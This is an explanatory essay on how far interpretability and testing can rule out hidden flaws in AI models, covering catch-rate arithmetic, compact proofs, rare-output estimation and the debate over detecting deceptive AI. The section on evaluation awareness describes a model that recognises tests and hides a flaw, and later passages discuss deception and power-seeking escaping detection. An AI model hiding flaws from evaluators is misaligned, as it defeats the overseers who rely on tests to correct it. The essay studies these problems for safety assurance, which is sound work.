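An incomplete explanation can help rule out a specific flaw. If a hospital suspects that its model for detecting pneumonia relies on the make of the scanner, researchers can check whether the make affects the model's answers, even if they cannot explain how the model recognises pneumonia. Ruling out every hidden flaw is much harder, because that includes flaws nobody has suspected.

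### The inference from a clean search

Suppose that 10 percent of models like this one have a hidden flaw. When there is a flaw, the search finds it 60 percent of the time, which is its **catch rate**. It also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound models. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a flaw, and the search misses 40 of them. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. The chance that a model has a flaw after a clean search is therefore:

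40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%

In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the search, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate:

chance of a flaw after a clean search = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

| Catch rate | Chance of a flaw, if it was 10% before | Chance of a flaw, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 30% |
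| 95% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% |

In the first row, the search flags sound models as often as flawed ones, so a clean result is no evidence that a model is sound. Otherwise, the false-alarm rate matters little here. With a catch rate of 60 percent, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases the chance of a flaw after a clean result only from 4.5 to 5.3 percent. The hospital mainly needs to know the catch rate and how common flaws were to begin with.

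### Why the catch rate is hard to know

Auditing games measure the catch rate only for flaws that researchers thought to plant, and that rate depends on how they planted them. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, one tool's success rate fell from 41.1 to 10.8 percent when the training method changed. If the false-alarm rate were 5 percent and the initial chance of a flaw were 10 percent, a search that found nothing would lower that chance to 6.4 percent at the higher success rate, but only to 9.4 percent at the lower one.

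Repeating the search does not necessarily help. Suppose the hospital thinks the search is equally likely to have a 95 percent or a 5 percent chance of finding the relevant kind of flaw. One clean search lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 to 5.5 percent. Ten clean searches lower it only to 5.3 percent, because a search with a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw would probably come back clean ten times whether or not there was one. If each search had a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others, ten clean searches would lower the chance of a flaw to about 0.02 percent.

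Measures of how completely a tool describes a model cannot replace a catch rate. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues created artificial data in which they knew every feature. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variance. An auditor who saw only the variance figure could easily think that the autoencoder had found nearly all the features.

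In real models nobody knows the true features, but the gap may be large there too. About 65 percent of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the dictionary covers about 1 percent of them. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts require larger dictionaries to capture. An auditor with a dictionary of limited size is therefore likely to miss a flaw that involves a rare concept.

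### Compact proofs

A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, so it avoids the problem of an unknown catch rate. If the set is small enough, running the model on every input proves how accurate it is. For larger sets, researchers have to replace some of the runs with reasoning about how the model works. A **compact proof** establishes a model's performance with much less computation than running every case.

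In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The models have one layer and one attention head, and they get 99.92 percent of the inputs right on average.

The head gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, that difference is usually enough for the model to output 41.

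They then wrote proofs that used different amounts of this explanation. One relies on the fact that, for this design, success on certain simple inputs guarantees success on more complicated ones. For example, if a model correctly answers the related inputs with at most three different numbers, such as "10, 10, 50, 20" and "30, 30, 50, 20", it must also correctly answer "10, 30, 50, 20". The number of cases to check is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. Shorter proofs also use the explanation of how attention depends on size.

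| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Proofs that used an understanding of the model were far shorter than a proof that runs every input, but their guarantees were no better. Among proofs of about the same length, a more accurate explanation gave a better guarantee. Some of the shortest proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. In the family of proofs where accuracy and the guarantee were most clearly related, how well this simplification fitted a model accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee.

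The guarantees get worse because a proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts could do. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each of +1 or −1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 10. Someone who cannot prove that they are independent has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified three parts of the attention calculation separately, the largest combined error they could not rule out was orders of magnitude bigger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network.

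Even a good guarantee of this kind allows many failures. A model with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 percent could get up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, and the proof does not identify them. The average model actually gets about 13,000 wrong. The method also works for measures other than accuracy, but somebody has to define the inputs and the standard formally, and nobody can list every possible chest X-ray.

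*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to test explanations, since an inaccurate explanation leads to a weak guarantee. A practical obstacle is that researchers had to write each proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets out a general recipe. It starts from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared set of features, and follows the error through the model:

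error after a layer ≤ K · (error before the layer) + new error in the layer

K is the most that a layer can magnify an error. If K is 3 and each layer adds a new error of 1, the limit on the total error grows from 1 to 4, 13 and 40 over four layers. The recipe gives a meaningful guarantee within a single layer of neurons, but for a whole model the limits are too loose to guarantee anything, even for a language model with only 33 million weights that writes children's stories.

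Much of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders that concentrate each neuron's input on one feature. When they kept only the largest feature at each neuron in the model's middle layer, one of these crosscoders retained 63 percent of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary one. Better tools may thus make proofs easier, but extending this work from one layer to a whole model will still take much more work.

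Another option is to prove something about all inputs close to a known one. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate whether an attention pattern observed on one input must hold for every input within a stated distance. They can prove, for example, that the same tokens keep receiving the most attention. This rules out surprises close to the known input, but not on an unfamiliar kind of input.

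### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Without a proof, developers can try to estimate how likely a dangerous output is. Ordinary testing will almost certainly find nothing whether the true probability is one in 10 billion or one in 100 billion billion, but a developer whose model answers billions of questions needs to know which it is.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often a model would predict a particular token. They tested the methods on three small transformers and eight artificial sources of text. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

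**Importance sampling** takes inputs from a different source, in which the output is more common, and then corrects for the change:

estimate = average of p(x)/q(x) over all sampled inputs, counting 0 when the output does not occur

Here p(x) is the normal probability of input x, and q(x) is its probability in the new source. Suppose an output occurs only when the input contains a symbol normally found in one input in a million. Researchers add the symbol to half of their inputs, so each input with the symbol has a weight p(x)/q(x) of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. If 200 of 1,000 inputs then produce the output, its estimated normal probability is 200 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in 2.5 million.

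Activation extrapolation uses activations recorded on ordinary inputs to estimate how often activations would reach the range that leads to the output, so researchers don't need an input that produces it. One version splits each activation list into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. This version treats the two parts as independent, so its estimate can be badly wrong if they are related.

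Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate. But importance sampling has the same weakness as a search for flaws, because its estimate is zero if it never finds an input that produces the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this often happened with the rarest outputs. They also point out that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which a developer could not do.

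Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. It starts with many typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the output, generates more like them and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the activations at each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

Which method is best depends on how harmful underestimates are compared with overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised the two about equally, their method did better than the combination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly as well on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the combination method did better because it tends to estimate too high. Overestimating is the safer mistake for a developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe, although it could lead the developer to hold back a safe model.

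These experiments concern a single next token, whereas harmful behaviour usually involves many tokens. Parulekar and Liu describe work closer to practical use, in which Angell and colleagues (2026) steer a model's activations to make harmful answers to a given question more common, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unsteered model would produce them. This method needs far fewer answers than ordinary sampling, but somebody still has to choose the question and define the harm.

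A more ambitious approach is to calculate the probability from the weights without running the network on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple networks with random weights. Its method calculates how each layer changes the average, spread and more detailed statistics of the inputs. Using about as much computation as running 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. With the same amount of computation, ordinary sampling would have been less accurate than guessing zero.

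Random networks are a favourable case because their weights have no hidden structure. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. They expect a solution to need information about how training produced the weights, and they conjecture that with this information, this kind of reasoning can match any method of estimation. If they are right, we should be able to estimate, without running any games, how often one chess program would beat another.

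### When a model recognises a test

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. **Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a search would find a flaw 95 percent of the time if the model did not recognise the test. If the model recognises nine searches out of ten and hides the flaw each time, the catch rate falls to 9.5 percent. A search that finds nothing then lowers a 10 percent chance of a flaw only to 9.6 percent.

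AI companies publish system cards, which report the abilities and safety tests of new models. A low rate of bad behaviour in a system card could mean that the model is safe or that it recognised the tests. Analysing the model's activations may help to distinguish these possibilities. Orgad and colleagues list Anthropic's analysis of activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude as an example of interpretability that informs practical decisions.

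Researchers can look for a direction in the activations that separates obvious tests from ordinary requests, subtract it while the model answers, and repeat the safety tests. If bad behaviour rises from 1 to 5 percent, some of the earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But changing activations can also damage a model, so the researchers need to check that subtracting a random direction of the same size does not cause the same rise. If bad behaviour does not rise, that is reassuring only to the extent that the direction captures how the model recognises tests.

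Anthropic has used steering to study evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who heads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says that simple steering worked better in that work than more complex methods. He also suggests an approach that doesn't require activations, which is to edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it is not in a test.

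### The dispute over interpretability as assurance

Amodei argues that because people cannot see a model's mechanisms, they cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. Conversation alone is a poor way to detect a deceptive model, and he compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. His long-term goal is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably find problems such as deception, power-seeking and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. He expected it within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

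Even if Anthropic reaches that goal, a clean scan may leave considerable doubt. If "most" means 60 percent, the chance of a flaw after a clean scan is still 4.5 percent, using the numbers above.

Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and explains why in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a personal essay from 2025. Nanda argues that people who distrust behavioural tests often fail to hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools are also error-prone, and proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception would be extremely hard because researchers could always have missed one. Nanda doubts that either approach can provide something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe from a superintelligent system. The essay allows that breakthroughs could change this, and that large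 numbers of AI researchers might achieve them, for example by inspecting every feature in a dictionary.

Nanda still thinks interpretability is useful as an additional source of evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods. Suppose the hospital runs a behavioural search and an internal search, each with a catch rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Two clean results lower the chance of a flaw from 10 to 1.9 percent if the searches' mistakes are independent, but only to 4.5 percent, the same as one clean result, if the second search always gives the same result as the first. The benefit depends on how much the errors overlap, which is as hard to measure for unknown flaws as the catch rate. For instance, both searches might miss a flaw with a rare trigger because nobody used an input that contains the trigger.

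In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested avoiding the difficulty of proving a negative by understanding 99.9 percent of a model, then running only that part and leaving out the rest. Another commenter doubted that any existing explanation covers more than 20 to 50 percent of even the small parts that researchers have studied. A reconstruction made from features can also reproduce behaviour that nobody understands, because the exact strengths of the features may contain information that their names leave out. The suggestion would therefore work only with a much stricter standard for understanding a model.

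A further comment questioned whether it is necessary to prove that deception is absent. It may be enough to know whether successive models are becoming more or less deceptive, which would require a much less complete explanation. But a decline in measured deception is reassuring only if the measure still works on models that are better at hiding it.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors to recognise harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on requests unlike those in the training data. Detectors based on sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found that simple methods could achieve similar results to autoencoders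 in identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality data, tasks for which autoencoders had at first seemed promising.

The researchers in these comparisons already knew what they wanted to detect, which favours probes. The main attraction of an autoencoder is that it might reveal something unexpected, so autoencoders could still be useful for finding unknown flaws. But the results remove one reason for trusting them, because a tool that has trouble detecting a known danger in unfamiliar data gives little assurance that it would detect an unknown one.

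Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of work on mechanisms have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and they blame a mistaken assumption at the foundation of the field. This is too harsh as a general verdict. Gurnee and colleagues used their explanation of line breaking to predict an error that few people would have thought to test for, and Huang and colleagues predicted many wrong answers from variables inside a model. But neither group could have used its explanation to show that a model had no other failures. Hendrycks and Hiscott's scepticism is much stronger as an objection to relying on interpretability for that kind of assurance.

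By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems tied to a specific safety goal and checking methods on measurable tasks with current models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes" and argued for combining many methods. On a task with known answers, the team can measure how many problems a tool catches and drop it if a simpler one does better. The team can't measure this for flaws that nobody has identified, so a tool's record on known problems may be a poor guide to how many unknown ones it would miss.
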